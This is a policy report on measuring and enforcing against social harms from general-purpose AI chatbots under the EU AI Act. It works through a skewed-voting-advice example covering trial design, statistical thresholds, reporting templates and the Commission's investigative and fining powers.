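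The size of the experiment depends on whether the team is willing to deliberately give people skewed answers, which is an ethical choice. Suppose 30% of voters would choose a badly matching party anyway, and a skewed answer raises this to 35%. If the team deliberately gives one group skewed answers, it needs about 1,400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If it lets the chatbot answer normally, only one answer in five is skewed, so the difference shrinks to one percentage point and the team needs about 33,000 people per group.

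Deliberately misleading voters before a real election is hard to defend. Researchers normally tell participants afterwards how they were misled, but an immediate correction also removes the effect the researchers might want to measure a month later. They could use invented parties, which makes the choice less realistic, or run the study just after an election and correct the misleading advice long before the next one.

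Most studies of this kind are far smaller. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 uplift studies, mostly on other subjects such as biology. The median study had 110 participants. If a study of that size split voters into two equal groups, each group of 55 would contain about three who followed a skewed answer.

Researchers disagree about how much statistical power matters. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do rather than aim for statistical power. The guidelines on randomised trials recommend a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the required sample from 1,400 voters to about 2,300. Description is a better start for a harm that nobody understands yet, such as emotional dependence.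 But the risk model needs a number for following, and three followers are too few to estimate it.

### Trials that last weeks

Trust and dependence take time to develop. In the best-known trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They split participants into nine groups, each combining one format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with one type of topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked).

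Across all groups, loneliness fell very slightly, and so did contact with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effects from those of holidays or the season. At the end, participants who had spent more time chatting were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. The regression coefficient for daily use was 0.10 for emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led them to chat more.

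The comparison of voice and text is stronger because a computer assigned people to groups at random. After adjusting for time spent, people who used voice were less dependent than those who used text, with coefficients of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the expressive one. But voice also increased the time people spent, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the expressive voice, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can distort the comparison.

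Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial is weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial with the comparison group that this trial lacked. Its participants either chatted with Replika, a companion chatbot, or played word games, and the researchers checked every day that they had done so.

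The length of a trial can even affect whether it finds a benefit or a harm. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt better right after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, but the researchers don't know whether the benefit lasts. A short-term benefit is compatible with the lower well-being among Character.AI users a year later.

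Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a shorter trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had access to earlier conversations, some to information from a questionnaire, and some to no information about the user. Participants' views of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. This is a reason for studies of voting advice not to rely only on participants who are new to the chatbot, since someone who has used it daily for a year may respond differently.

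Trials of this length are expensive for a small contract. Participants' pay in the five-day trial came to about $47,000, at $20 an hour plus a completion bonus. Twenty-eight sessions of the same length would cost about $240,000 in pay alone, roughly half of the sociotechnical lot's annual budget.

### Usage logs

A provider can have software label millions of real conversations and give researchers only the totals, so nobody reads individual messages. OpenAI did something similar alongside MIT's 28-day trial. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), most users in the sample had fairly neutral or practical conversations, but a small group of heavy users often showed emotional attachment. The trial included few such users, so each method covered something the other missed.

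A provider could use its logs to see how many voters ask for advice, in which languages and how vaguely, but not how anyone voted. Software that searches the logs for a rare behaviour also produces many false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns voting advice, and the software detects 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only about 8% of the flagged conversations would be about voting advice, so the provider has to check a sample by hand and correct the total.

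Privacy rules can leave the people at greatest risk out of the results. A provider may withhold totals for very small groups so that no one can be identified, and in the voting example these groups could include minority-language users in particular regions. Combining regions would keep those users in the results.

### Simulated voters

A team can also ask a language model to answer a study's questions as a thousand made-up voters, each with an age, a home region and a set of opinions. This takes about a day and requires no participants. It helps the team find confusing questions and check that the analysis works before real people take part.

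Simulating voters with a language model is a poor way to estimate how many voters follow advice, because the bias that Jackson and colleagues report in language models' estimates could also affect simulated voters. Before relying on a simulation, a team could check whether it reproduces a known result, such as the fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 in the persuasion experiments. A match would be weak evidence if the model had learned the published result in training.

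### Access to data and research ethics

Providers hold the logs of their own chatbots, and companies that build products on a model usually hold their own users' logs. The AI Office's contractors have neither set of logs, although the Commission can demand information from a provider.

Measure 3.5 of the Code, in Zacherl's edition, requires signatories to give enough independent outside evaluators free access to three things:

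- the most capable version of the model on the market;
- its chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before answering;
- the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chain of thought.

A signatory doesn't have to do this if its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already judged safe. The list doesn't include users' conversations. Privacy-preserving analysis of logs is only one of the example methods signatories must consider when monitoring a model.

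The chain of thought might show whether the chatbot overlooked a small party or considered and rejected it, though written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer. The chain of thought also can't show what voters did next. A signatory may delay publication of an evaluator's findings by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, so an evaluator who discovers skewed advice five weeks before an election might be unable to warn voters in time.

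The DSA lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines, but the Code gives outside evaluators no similar right to chat logs. Data protection law also limits what a willing provider can share. The GDPR gives special protection to health data and to political opinions, which questions about voting reveal. Researchers need explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use such data, and removing names doesn't make a message anonymous if it mentions the writer's village and job. Researchers can instead ask volunteers to download their chat histories and donate the relevant parts. This doesn't require the provider's permission, but the volunteers may not be typical users.

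Publishing transcripts is risky even with consent. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 examples and withheld the rest under a UK AI Security Institute policy, because transcripts often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model.

Ethics committees also have to consider harm during the study. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed the chatbot making conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions before the main trial. They later told participants which group they had been in and offered to delete their data. It would be hard to justify assigning lonely people to hours of daily chatbot use to see whether they became dependent. A team could instead recruit heavy chatbot users and randomly offer some of them help to cut down, with support for anyone who found this distressing.

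### Briefings and incident reports

The tender also pays for regular briefings, which add to the AI Office's own monitoring. The European Commission gives five example subjects. The table, whose entries are invented, shows what a briefing on voting advice might contain.

| Subject | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| New models | A provider has released a new version, so the team will rerun the voting test |
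| Sources of risk | A search engine now shows AI summaries above results about parties |
| Elicitation techniques | Short, vague questions produce more skewed answers than full lists of opinions |
| Safeguards | One chatbot now links to each party's programme |
| Incidents | A local party complains that chatbots never mention it |

Signatories must report serious incidents separately under Commitment 9 of the Code. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. Companies have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 days for a death. They have 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, and for breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm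 is enough to require a report. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

Like incident databases, these reports miss harms that nobody notices, and one bad recommendation to a voter is hardly a serious incident. The harm comes from the 60,000 skewed answers taken together, which no single user can see. In recruitment, an employer may see only its own few hundred applicants, and the model's provider may never learn who got an interview. Unlawful discrimination would count as a breach of fundamental-rights law, but the 15-day reporting period doesn't begin until the provider knows about it.

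Slow harms therefore need regular measurement. The consortium could repeat the survey of chatbot use every few months and rerun the voting test after each major update. A provider could also look for clusters of similar complaints and add them to its incident reports.

Signatories may have to update a Model Report because of such findings, even without an incident. They must do so when new evidence suggests that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate, or when people's use of the model changes materially. For their most capable models, they must send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed or a more capable model will replace it within a month.

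### Models that change during a study

A provider may update its model several times during a year-long trial, so participants may have used several different models. The provider may also have replaced the model by the time the researchers publish, so the results may apply to one that is no longer sold. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that results are harder to interpret when models are updated during a study, users' habits change, or control groups use AI anyway.

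One remedy is for the provider to keep a snapshot of the model available until the trial ends, so that everyone is tested with the same version. The results may still describe an old model, but they can be useful, because deciding whether a risk is systemic probably requires comparing newer and older models.

Paskov and colleagues also list phased rollouts and natural experiments. If a provider gives a new version to a randomly chosen tenth of its users first, researchers can compare them with the rest while both versions are in use. But companies often release new models to paying customers first, and those customers may differ from other users in many ways.

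A faster approach is to update the parts of the risk model separately. The team can test a new version's answers within days and keep its earlier estimate of how often users follow skewed answers until it has a reason to change it. Suppose an update halves the share of skewed answers to 10%. If users still follow 5% of them, the estimate falls from 3,000 misdirected votes to 1,500. If the new version is also more persuasive and the rate rises to 8%, the estimate is 2,400. The team could check for that rise with a short experiment instead of repeating a year-long trial.

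There is some evidence that people's responses change more slowly than the models. Hackenburg and colleagues used six AI models from four companies, and their estimates didn't differ meaningfully between the three opinion experiments. But the experiments took place within a few months of each other, and all used text. A new voice or a long memory could change how people respond, so a team should repeat its user study after such changes.

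The consortium's contract ends in December 2028. A year-long trial might need six months to design and approve and another four to analyse, so the AI Office would have to order it by early 2027.

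## Judging and reporting the results

Suppose the provider in the voting example updates its model, and the team retests the new version with 400 prompts. The chatbot gives skewed advice in 60 answers, or 15%. To judge whether that is too many, the team needs a threshold, a value fixed in advance at which a result calls for a defined response. If the team sets the threshold after seeing the result, it can pick 10% and conclude that the rate is too high, or pick 20% and conclude that it is acceptable.

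### What a threshold can apply to

A threshold can apply to a capability, a rate of harmful answers or an estimated harm.

Capability thresholds work for weapons risks, because a model that can provide more information about pathogens is more dangerous if misused. They are poorly suited to skewed voting advice, because a more capable model can usually provide more information about small parties. A capability threshold could still make sense for persuasion, such as "shifts opinions as much as a professional canvasser does".

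A threshold for the rate of harmful answers, such as 10%, is quick to test, and the provider can respond by correcting the model. But it sets the same limit for a chatbot with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million. A limit on estimated harm, such as 1,500 misdirected votes, is closer to what people care about, but it depends on every guess in the risk model. A model can also cross it without changing if more voters start to use it.

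The team can set the limit on harm first and use it to calculate the highest acceptable rate of skewed answers. On the first estimates in the risk model, 300,000 voters use the model and 5% of those who get a skewed answer follow it, so a 10% rate produces 1,500 misdirected votes. If a user study later finds that 10% follow the advice, the rate must fall to 5% to stay within the same limit. The team should therefore record the limit, the rate and the reasoning that connects them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) found that companies' safety frameworks often leave the rationale for their thresholds implicit. In the voting example, the team might set the limit at 1,500 votes because a party won the last seat at the previous election by that margin.

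Under the Code of Practice, each provider sets its own thresholds. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asks OpenAI to adopt measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce, and to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one. For the AI Office's own tests, contractors will propose thresholds in workshops. The contractors can calculate how many votes each threshold would put at risk, but how many a democracy should tolerate is a political question. An official who answers to the public should choose that number and record the date of the decision.

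### Tiers, margins and other criteria in the Code

Under the Code, a signatory estimates each risk (Measure 3.4) and decides whether it is acceptable (Measure 4.1). In Zacherl's edition, the signatory normally makes that decision using risk tiers, which are defined levels of systemic risk. It must define the tiers by the model's capabilities and may also use propensities or risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The signatory also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

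If tiers don't suit a risk, and it isn't one of the four specified risks, the signatory may use "other appropriate" criteria. A company could then adopt a 10% limit on skewed answers without tying it to a capability. But this flexibility also weakens the requirement. The Code requires tiers to be measurable but doesn't say the same of other criteria, and it calls for forecasts only where a company has defined tiers. A company could write that bias is acceptable if its experts find no serious concern. It would still have to justify that criterion, but the AI Office would have little to measure it against.

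The legal category of a harm therefore affects what kind of threshold a company needs. If skewed voting advice counts as harmful manipulation, which is a specified risk, the company must define tiers by capability. A limit on skewed answers could supplement those tiers but not replace them.

Signatories must also add a safety margin that allows for changes in the model, weaknesses in the assessment and safeguards that may fail. In the earlier invented results, web search removed about a third of the skewed answers. A provider that wants to keep skewed answers below 10% even in products without search would therefore have to keep them below about 6.7% in products with it.

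Two further provisions let a company judge its model against other models. The first is the Code's category of "similarly safe or safer" models. A company can treat a model as a safe reference if it came out before the Code, the company knows it well, and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new model then qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- the company foresees no materially different risk scenario;
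- the new model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk;
- the company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

A low capability score gives little reassurance about voting advice, because a weaker model may know even less about small parties. The third condition provides the real protection, but a company that has never tested for skew can easily meet it.

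The second provision, the "marginal-risk" clause in companies' own frameworks, covers cases where a company considers pushing ahead because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe system. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Pointing to competitors is especially tempting for social harms, because if every chatbot misleads voters, one more seems to add little, and every provider could use that excuse.

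### Social harms in companies' own frameworks

Jackson and colleagues recount that 16 developers signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and that companies have published safety frameworks since. A few, including Google DeepMind, already had one. Most of the frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks, and the three described here include no social harm except manipulation.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed OpenAI's categories as biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also has a research list that includes long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks. Neither list includes manipulation.

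Google DeepMind added manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in version 3.0, in September 2025. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* quotes the new threshold, which covers models whose powers could be "misused to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes settings. The word "misused" seems to require someone with a bad purpose, so a badly informed chatbot would fall outside the threshold. The contents page of version 3.1 still lists manipulation among the misuse risks. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) considers the update an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

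Anthropic has two frameworks. The thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Manipulation appears only in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers the same four risks as the Code. The Code may well have prompted Anthropic to include manipulation there. If so, companies will probably add discrimination only after a regulator names it.

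According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains rather than only catastrophic ones. Large developers also commonly report scores on BBQ, the bias benchmark that Prandi and colleagues examined. But no category in the three frameworks above would make a bad score a reason to delay a release.

Adding social harms to these frameworks might not achieve much unless companies also make firmer commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or check whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%.

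Model Reports could contain more about social harms, but companies submit them to the AI Office rather than publish them. Any summary that a signatory publishes under Measure 10.2 needs to contain only high-level descriptions, and a "similarly safe" model needs no summary. The public may therefore never learn why a company decided that discrimination was or wasn't a systemic risk.

### Is 15% really above 10%?

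The 400 prompts are a sample of all the voting questions that people might ask, so the true rate of skewed answers could be higher or lower than 15%. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for it. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for percentages because it stays reliable with small samples and with rates close to zero. For an observed share *p* in *n* answers, its two ends are:

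(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 400, the interval runs from 11.8% to 18.8%. The whole interval is above 10%, so the model seems to have failed.

The formula assumes that the 400 answers are independent, but they aren't. The team wrote 40 situations, such as a young renter who worries about crime, and worded each one in 10 different ways. If the chatbot has no information about the party that suits the renter, it will probably fail on most of the ten. The within-situation correlation measures this from 0, where the wordings behave like unrelated questions, to 1, where all ten always get the same verdict. If it is 0.3, the design effect, which is the factor by which the repetition shrinks the effective sample, is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7. The 400 answers then contain about as much information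 as 108 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 9.5% and 22.9%, which now includes 10%.

More wordings barely help, as the table shows for the same 15% result and the same correlation.

| Design | Answers | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 situations, 10 wordings | 400 | 108 | 9.5–22.9% |
| 40 situations, 100 wordings | 4,000 | 130 | 9.9–22.1% |
| 200 situations, 2 wordings | 400 | 308 | 11.4–19.4% |
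| 400 situations, 1 wording | 400 | 400 | 11.8–18.8% |

With 40 situations, the effective sample can never exceed 40 ÷ 0.3, or about 133, however many wordings the team adds. A language model can produce paraphrases in seconds, so it is easy to build a test that looks much larger than its effective sample. New situations take more work, because each one requires thinking of a different kind of voter. Two wordings per situation are probably a good compromise, since one wouldn't show how much the phrasing matters.

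The correlation is itself an estimate. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the interval would again lie above 10%, so the team should decide how to calculate the correlation before knowing which value it would prefer.

With 40 situations in 10 wordings and a correlation of 0.3, the possible results fall into three groups:

- with 17 or fewer skewed answers, the interval lies below 10%;
- with 63 or more, it lies above 10%;
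- with 18 to 62, it includes 10%.

The result of 60 is just inside the inconclusive group. It doesn't prove that the model exceeds the limit, and it certainly doesn't prove that the model is within it. A provider applying the Code's safety margin should treat this as a failure, because the margin has to allow for uncertainty in the assessment. The AI Office would need a better test before claiming that the model was over the limit. The sensible next step for both is to write more situations.

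Putting 15% into the risk model gives 2,250 misdirected votes. The interval of 9.5% to 22.9% gives a range of about 1,400 to 3,400, but that reflects only the uncertainty from sampling prompts. If between 2% and 20% of voters follow a skewed answer, the range is 900 to 9,000 even with the rate fixed at 15%. Reporting only the narrower range would greatly overstate how much the team knew.

### Many languages and small groups

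Suppose the team runs the same test in all 24 official languages, and the true rate in every language is exactly 10%. Each language has a 2.5% chance of producing an interval wholly above the threshold by luck. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.975^24, or about 46%. If the team also splits each language into three age groups, it makes 72 comparisons, and the chance that at least one appears to fail by luck rises to about 84%.

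The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With 24 languages, a language would need 76 skewed answers out of 400 to count as above the threshold, instead of 63. The team would then overlook more real problems, which a regulator may consider worse than false alarms. A two-stage test avoids much of this difficulty. The team flags languages using the ordinary interval, then retests only the flagged languages, using new situations. On average, fewer than one of the 24 languages would be flagged by chance, and it would rarely fail twice. The team should also list the languages and groups before testing, and label anything it notices afterwards as a lead to follow up.

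Averages can also hide a real failure. Suppose a later version of the model gives skewed answers to 3% of majority-language users but still to 65% of minority-language users, who make up a tenth of all users. The weighted average is 9.2%, so the model meets the 10% limit, yet 975 of the 1,380 votes it misdirects come from minority-language users. Applying the limit to each listed group as well as to the average would catch this failure. A limit on the ratio between groups would work less well, because the ratio gets worse when the provider improves the answers only for the majority, even though nobody is worse off.

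Averages can hide weaknesses, as the EuroSafeAI index shows. In Emmerson and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B have almost identical average safety scores, at 72.4 and 72.3. When only the weakest answer to each item counts, Llama falls to 36 and Gemma to 50. Combining different risks into one score has a similar effect. Harmful manipulation is the lowest of the four risk scores for seven of the nine companies on the dashboard, but the overall grade doesn't show this.

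### The reference procedure and the report

The Commission's tender calls for a reference procedure and a reporting template, which can share one list of eight items. Before running the test, the team fills in the first four items, along with the threshold and the method for calculating uncertainty. It fills in the rest of the list afterwards. The table compares the list with what the Code requires in a provider's Model Report, mainly under Measure 7.3.

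| Item | Entry for the voting test | Nearest requirement for a Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do more than 10% of answers recommend a clearly worse match? | The tests and tasks, and how the company scored them |
| Scope | One election, eight parties, two languages | Assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products |
| Model version | Version and date; system prompt; web search on | The versions on the market and how they differ (Measure 7.1) |
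| Elicitation | Short questions in voters' own style, with no expert prompting | How the company elicited the model |
| Data | All 400 prompts and answers, with both scorers' marks | All relevant results, and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation |
| Uncertainty | 40 situations, correlation 0.3, interval 9.5–22.9% | Risk estimates, but no explicit demand for an interval around a test score |
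| What the result does not show | Whether any voter followed the advice | No direct equivalent |
| What would change it | A new version; a product without search; new party programmes | Conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2) |

The Code is strong on method and on disclosure to the AI Office. Measure 7.3 also calls for comparisons of scores with those of humans, where applicable, and between model versions and test settings. The Code is weaker on statistics. Its glossary mentions sample size, statistical significance and statistical power only as possible ways of showing that a test is sound, so a signatory could report "15%" without stating how many situations it was based on. A template for the AI Office should make the number of independent situations a compulsory field.

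Five random samples may also be too few to show a harm that appears in a minority of answers. If 15% of answers are skewed, there is a 44% chance that a sample of five will include none of them. The AI Office can ask for more, and its own template should require, say, ten answers scored as skewed and ten scored as sound, all chosen at random. Readers could then see what the scorers counted as skewed and whether they missed anything.

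The entry "What the result does not show" should appear beside the headline figure, not in an appendix. Users of the EuroSafeAI dashboard were less sure of the scores' limits than of their meaning, and they gave mixed answers on how to read missing evidence and on whether an overall score is enough to call a company safe. For the voting test, the entry should say that the 400 prompts came from made-up voters, that the test covered one election, and that the team didn't measure whether anyone acted on the advice.

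The last item needs events or dates that someone can check, because no one would reopen the file over a line like "further research may change this finding". In a useful entry, the team would commit to repeating the test within ten working days of a new model version, and to withdrawing the finding if a sample of 200 new situations gives an interval below 10%.

Even a complete report can arrive too late to be useful. If the AI Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send an interim report first and the full Model Report up to 15 business days after the model reaches the market. The interim report must give the reasons for releasing the model but need not include the test results that Measure 7.3 requires. A provider that updated its chatbot two weeks before an election could tell the office that the risk was acceptable and deliver the evidence after the vote.

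## Using the assessment in enforcement

If an assessment finds that a model gives skewed voting advice, the AI Office can act on it only through the powers that the AI Act gives the Commission over providers. Most of these powers are in Articles 89 to 94, and Article 101 allows fines. The Commission needs almost no evidence to start monitoring a provider, but it must establish an intentional or negligent breach before it can fine one. The same assessment may therefore be enough to start monitoring but too weak to support a fine.

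The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure for model evaluations and for the proceedings that can end in a fine. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Suppose the consortium has replaced its inconclusive test of the voting chatbot with a better one that uses 200 new situations in two wordings each. The chatbot again gives skewed advice in 15% of answers, but the interval now runs from 11.4% to 19.4%, entirely above the 10% limit. The provider's Model Report covers deliberate manipulation but doesn't mention voting advice.

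### Monitoring, alerts and requests for information

Under Article 89, the AI Office monitors whether providers comply with the Act, including whether signatories keep to the Code, and it doesn't need to suspect a breach to do so. An official can use the consortium's risk model as a checklist, looking for each step of the pathway in the Model Report. In this case, the official would find nothing about voters who receive unintentionally bad advice.

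Article 89 also gives companies that build products on a model the right to complain about its provider. Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry. A firm whose voting assistant runs on the model could submit its own test results. A local political party that the chatbot omits doesn't have this right, but it can use the Complaint Tool. According to the European Commission, the tool covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, including chatbots whose maker also developed the underlying model.

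Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The panel has 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). An alert has to give facts and reasons, so the workshop's one-sentence description of the harm would be specific enough, unlike a phrase such as "damage to democracy". It is harder to show a risk at Union level with a test of one national election. If the skew comes from a lack of text about small parties, it should appear in other member states too, and the consortium can run a light test in several of them before the panel drafts an alert.

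Next, under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents that a provider must keep and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. The panel can also ask the Commission to send a request.

A sociotechnical assessment makes these requests much more precise. Without one, an official might ask how the company manages risks to democracy and receive twenty pages about its values. With the risk model, the official can ask:

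- whether the company considered skewed voting advice when it identified systemic risks, and why it left it out;
- how many people in the country use the model, and in which languages they ask about parties;
- what share of answers were skewed in the previous version, if the company tested it.

The second answer would replace a guess in the risk model with a real figure. The AI Office can also use the private test to check the provider's answers. If the provider says its chatbot matches voters to parties accurately, a 15% rate of skewed answers in the test is a reason to doubt that claim. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer without first proving that the underlying risk is systemic.

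### The Commission's own evaluation

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* gives two grounds on which the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the first is that the provider's answers are insufficient. Officials should record which questions the provider left unanswered, since it may later argue that it supplied enough information.

The implementing rules allow the Commission much broader access than an outside tester normally gets. It can ask for access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), source code and hosting infrastructure, at any level that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission must specify the access and the deadline in its decision, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

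For the voting test, investigators would mainly want to switch off the system prompt and web search, and to run an older version for comparison. They would have no obvious need for the weights. The Commission's power to make the provider disable any logging of the evaluation might be more useful to them, because it protects private prompts far better than a promise to delete them. This protection covers formal evaluations, but not tests that contractors run on the same chatbot through ordinary accounts.

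User conversations aren't part of the model, so an investigator who wants totals from the logs would have to ask for them under Article 91.

The Commission may appoint experts from a list it draws up after a public call, directly from the Scientific Panel, or through a procurement procedure. It hired the consortium by tender, so the consortium may qualify through procurement, though the rules don't make clear whether a contract for other tasks is enough.

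A formal right of access to a model may not bring access in time. AFP reports in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express) that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. The delay matters less for most social harms, because they come from models the public already uses, and contractors can test those products without permission.

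### Corrective measures, procedural rights and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if the Commission's evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". Documents alone are not enough to justify the request. The Commission can also restrict the model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. If a provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

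The consortium can probably help most at this stage by testing whether a remedy works. Suppose the provider adds training data on small parties and offers this as a commitment. The team then runs 200 situations that it has held back, again in two wordings each, and 24 of the 400 answers (6%) are skewed. The interval is 3.9% to 9.2%, entirely below the limit. The team should run the same check for minority-language users.

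The assessment should also count what users would lose under a remedy. If a chatbot refused every question about voting, it would give no skewed answers, but more than 200,000 people would lose the sound advice they used to get. Withdrawing a general-purpose model from the whole EU because of its voting advice would almost certainly be disproportionate. Adding links to the parties' programmes would be much easier to justify.

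Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, in addition to those in the AI Act. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, and it normally gives the provider at least 10 working days to respond before taking the measure. The implementing rules add further rights in cases that may end in a fine. The Commission sends its preliminary findings, and the provider then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence.

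These periods are reasonable, but they are long compared with an election campaign. If the Commission issued its findings six weeks before polling day, the minimum time for a reply would take up half the remaining time. The rules therefore allow interim measures in urgent cases before formal proceedings open. The Commission needs a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It can then keep a model off the market. To use this power before an election, an office would need a finished test and an agreed threshold months in advance.

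Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the 3% limit with maximums of 6% under the DSA and 4% under the GDPR. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

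To fine a provider, the Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently, and must set the amount by the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. An assessment can help establish gravity by estimating how many people were harmed, and duration if the team has dated results for each version of the model. It can also help to show negligence. If the office had sent the provider the consortium's finding in January and the next Model Report still omitted voting advice, the provider could hardly claim that it had not been told about the risk.

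The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. A request for information or an evaluation restarts the five years, up to ten years in total, not counting time spent in court. This leaves time to study harms that develop slowly, since a year-long trial of emotional dependence could finish well within the period.

### What the Commission has done so far

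Sources disagree about when enforcement began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (26 August), Commissioner Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, so the requests can't date from 29 August. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post she published that weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

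The letters' legal form has also caused confusion. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called them "simple requests for information", according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, and Mätzler reports that they carried that title. The phrase has a technical meaning in the Act's separate rules for AI systems. Mondaq explains that under those rules, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply, and the Commission needs a formal decision to go further.

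Article 91, which covers models, doesn't distinguish simple requests from formal decisions. It requires the provider to supply the information. So "simple" seems to mean only that the Commission asked by letter, and a company that ignores the letter risks a fine. The Commission may still be lenient at first. Euractiv expects it to send a second request before fining anyone for not replying.

Some questions in the requests were about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Other questions were about copyright, including summaries of training data. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe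 and Asia received requests. Euractiv's account suggests that this figure refers to the copyright questions and that only some developers of the most advanced models got the security ones. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk also got extra questions about Article 55.

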